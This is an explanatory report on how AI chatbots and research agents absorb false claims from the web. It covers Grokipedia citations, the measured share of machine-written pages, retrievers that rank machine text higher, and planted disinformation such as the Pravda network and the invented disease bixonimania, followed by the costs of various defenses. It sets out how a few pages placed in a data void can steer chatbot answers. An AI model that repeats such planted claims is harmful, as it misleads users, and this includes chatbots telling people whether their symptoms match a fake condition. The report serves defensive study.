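In 2008 a student made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia's article on the animal. Newspapers used the name, and the article later cited one of them as its source, as Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014. An index that holds only the latest version of each page would show Wikipedia citing a newspaper, but dated copies of the article would show that the name appeared in Wikipedia first. Unlike a false figure, an invented nickname becomes real if enough people use it.

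AI assistants have since begun to cite Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Digibangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses* reports that in January 2026 *The Guardian* found ChatGPT citing it, mostly on fairly obscure subjects. The answers included claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the newspaper had already refuted. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on heavily covered subjects, such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. *The Guardian* saw similar citations in Anthropic's Claude. These examples don't show how often assistants cite Grokipedia. According to Herter (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia used as source in ChatGPT answers*, OpenAI replied that its search aims for a broad range of public sources and viewpoints, and that it has programs to filter out sources with low credibility.

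Many Grokipedia articles were copied directly from Wikipedia, so an agent that finds the same fact in both may have found only one source. Reports about chatbots citing Grokipedia can also repeat a single source. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds Google's Gemini to the list of assistants that do this. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated" and describes a news article, but an agent could easily store it as a separate finding by an international organization.

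This loop runs through the web and doesn't require training a model. An assistant whose model never changes will repeat a false claim as soon as a search returns it, and may stop once the page is gone from the index. Model collapse is a different problem, in which language models get worse because developers train them on the output of earlier models. Rare words and facts tend to disappear first, and developers can counter the collapse through their choice of training data.

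### How much of the web is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that language models had written or edited the text of about 24% of web pages in August 2026. This is the best current estimate, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

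The researchers used two detectors. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labeled examples of human and machine text. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to other language models. The researchers ran it only on English pages because it caught just 15% of machine-written text in a test in other languages. Both detectors miss some machine-written text and flag some human text. To correct for these errors, the researchers used texts of known authorship and crawls from before 2022, when hardly any pages can have contained machine-written text, so nearly every page flagged was a false positive. The estimate leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up about 42% of what Common Crawl captures.

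The share differs greatly between parts of the web:

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most linked-to sites (top 0.001% of domains) | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to sites (bottom 90% of domains) | 27.5% |

An operator who collects broadly to answer list questions will therefore take in more machine-written text than one who keeps to prominent sites. The least linked-to sites belong to small businesses, local organizations and individuals. Local news is affected too. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. These papers are the most likely to carry a second report of a council's decision.

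The 24% covers all the pages in a crawl, old and new, and the share among new pages must be higher. If a fraction r of pages is replaced each year, and the share among all pages is p and rises by g a year, the share among new pages is about p + g/r. Between January 2025 and August 2026, p averaged about 17% and g was 8.1 points. With the 27% yearly turnover that Paris and colleagues estimated for German university sites, about 47% of new pages would be machine-written (17 + 8.1/0.27). With a turnover of 50%, the figure would be 33%. These estimates are rough, because Common Crawl's true turnover may lie outside this range and the calculation ignores old pages later edited with a language model. The same calculation for 2023 and 2024, with the 27% turnover, gives about 23%. That fits a separate series by the company Graphite, which Visokay and colleagues describe. In that series, the machine-written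 share of new English articles rose sharply at first and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026.

These figures don't measure whether a text is false. An accurate council notice counts toward the 24% if the clerk had a language model tidy it up, while a false press release written by a human doesn't. The larger worry for source dependence is that language models make it very easy to turn one article into fifty that look unrelated.

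### Whether search favors machine-written text

If an original article and a machine-written version of it are both in the index, the ranking determines which one an agent reads. Several studies found that embedding models tend to rank the machine-written version higher, an effect researchers call source bias.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested when this preference arises. They took two collections in which every human passage had a counterpart with the same meaning, rewritten by the language model Llama 2. One collection, SciFact, has 5,183 scientific passages, and the other, NQ320K, has 109,739 passages that answer general questions. They put both versions in one pool and searched it with embedding models at different stages of training. The scores below are roughly the percentage of questions for which the right passage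 came first, in its human and its machine version:

| Model | SciFact: human | SciFact: machine | NQ320K: human | NQ320K: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before training on labeled questions | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Contriever, after | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, before | 5.3 | 20.3 | 33.2 | 19.7 |
| E5, after | 26.0 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

The last stage of training used MS MARCO, a large set of search questions matched with relevant passages, which developers commonly use to train embedding models. Before that stage, Contriever favored human text in both collections, while E5 favored human or machine text depending on the collection. Afterward, both models favored machine text in both collections. Training on machine-written passages also produced a strong bias toward machine text, while training on each collection's own human passages had inconsistent effects.

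The reason MS MARCO has this effect is less clear. Earlier researchers suspected that embedding models favor text that is easy to predict, as machine text usually is. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the embedding models themselves and found that predictability matched relevance hardly better than chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests instead that passages marked as relevant in training data share surface features with machine text, and that models therefore learn to treat that style as a sign of relevance.

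The results don't carry over directly to a commercial index. Llama 2 dates from 2023, both collections are tiny, and a search engine combines embeddings with many other signals. But the preference evidently depends on training, so an operator can measure it by adding rewritten copies of a few thousand pages to a test index and seeing which versions rank first. If the copies rank higher, the agent will more often read a copy instead of the original.

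### Planted claims

Some people publish false pages so that AI systems will repeat them. The most studied case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for the news-rating company NewsGuard, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documented links to the network's sites in chatbots' answers and among Wikipedia's sources, so an agent that trusts Wikipedia's references could reach the network through them.

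*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes NewsGuard's 33% figure. It criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Its own audit in April 2025 collected 416 answers by putting 13 questions to four chatbots several times. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

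Later audits counted other things again:

| Audit | Data or publication | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | March 2025 | Repeats a false Pravda claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025) | October 2025 | Contains Russian state-attributed content | 18% |
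| NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) | July 2026 | Doesn't clearly debunk a false claim | about 25% |

These percentages don't form a trend because the studies counted different things. ISD, a research institute, counted any material from state sources, even if it was true or the chatbot didn't endorse it. NPR, an American broadcaster, counted an answer as a failure if it reached the right conclusion but didn't start with it. Meta AI didn't warn about a fabricated story until the sixth paragraph of one answer. The six chatbots NPR tested left false claims wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did worse than the results did. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that Gemini and other assistants were still citing a sanctioned outlet, including for a claim that Ukraine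 puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

In the April 2025 audit, all 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from ten questions about narrow claims. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited the network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce, rather than to a successful campaign to manipulate the chatbots. Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can pick a subject that nobody else covers, and the paper acknowledges that people may create such voids on purpose. It adds that ordinary users will rarely see content from the network, but that reassurance doesn't apply to research agents that build lists, because nearly every row in a national list of permits is a data void. The permit for 8 Mill Lane, for example, has one council page and perhaps one newspaper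 article behind it.

In such a void, a few pages can be enough to mislead an AI system. Early in 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). By April, Copilot and Gemini were describing it as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of these answers were to questions about discolored eyelids that didn't name the condition. At least one preprint contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a lesson about training data, but the answers came so soon after publication that the chatbots seem more likely to have found the pages through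 live search. Some scientists then cited the preprints in their own papers, which gave crawlers apparently independent evidence for the disease.

That experiment tested the assistants of 2024, but the weakness persists. A BBC investigation found that misleading pages can influence Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and other major chatbots, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced. Governments other than Russia's also pay for such attempts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* summarizes a *Guardian* report from August 2026 about a fake American think tank that an advertising firm set up with Israeli government money. Its website published a hundred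 reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with an author's name. The column includes no measurement of whether any chatbot's answers changed.

### Defenses and what they shut out

Every defense against false pages also removes some true ones, and the losses fall mainly on new, small and dissenting sources.

**Source reputation** works well against known offenders, because blocking a network's domains removes millions of pages at once. It works less well when a false page sits on a respectable site, as the bixonimania preprints did. Establishing that a new site is reliable also takes time. To show with 95% confidence that a site is at least 95% accurate, a program needs to check about 60 facts without finding an error (0.95^60 = 0.046). A small council that publishes 12 permits a year would need five years to supply them. Counting links from other sites is a faster but poor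 way to judge reputation. Among the least linked-to 90% of domains, nearly three in four pages contain no machine-written text, so an operator who dropped all these domains to remove such text would mostly lose pages without any. Operators do less damage if they keep pages from sites with a low or unknown reputation and give them less weight only when another page contradicts them.

**Date limits** make an index ignore pages newer than a set age, which gives others time to correct false claims. The fact-checking charity Full Fact identified 39 major errors by chatbots in the first five months of a trial, including an answer that a fake council poster was official. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Waiting a few days before accepting the claims might have prevented those errors, but it doesn't help with a false claim that nobody ever checks.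 It also delays true news. If the council withdraws the Mill Lane permit on Monday, an index that ignores pages less than a week old will list the permit as valid until the following Monday. A compromise is to accept new pages at once from the body that made the decision and hold back only other sites' claims about it. The program should use the date a crawler first fetched a page, since a publisher can print any date it likes.

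**Requiring independent origins** deals with copying. The program uses links, quotations and shared errors to trace each page back to where its claim came from, then counts origins instead of pages. The newspaper and the two property websites then count as one origin for the claim of 60 homes. But many true facts have only one origin. If the program accepted only permits with two, it would delete most of the list, especially permits from small districts that no newspaper covers. A council is the authority on its own decisions, so one origin should be enough for the permit itself. For a report that the builder bribed an official, it is worth waiting for a second origin. For claims between these two cases, the index can keep the record and store its number of origins, so that an agent can tell a user which rows have only one.

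A majority of sources can be wrong even when they are independent. Berti-Equille and colleagues warned in 2009 against trying to make the web consistent, because people must be able to publish dissenting views. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and used it in its answer. A filter that required two independent sources, or an index that covered Turkish poorly, would have left only the false version.
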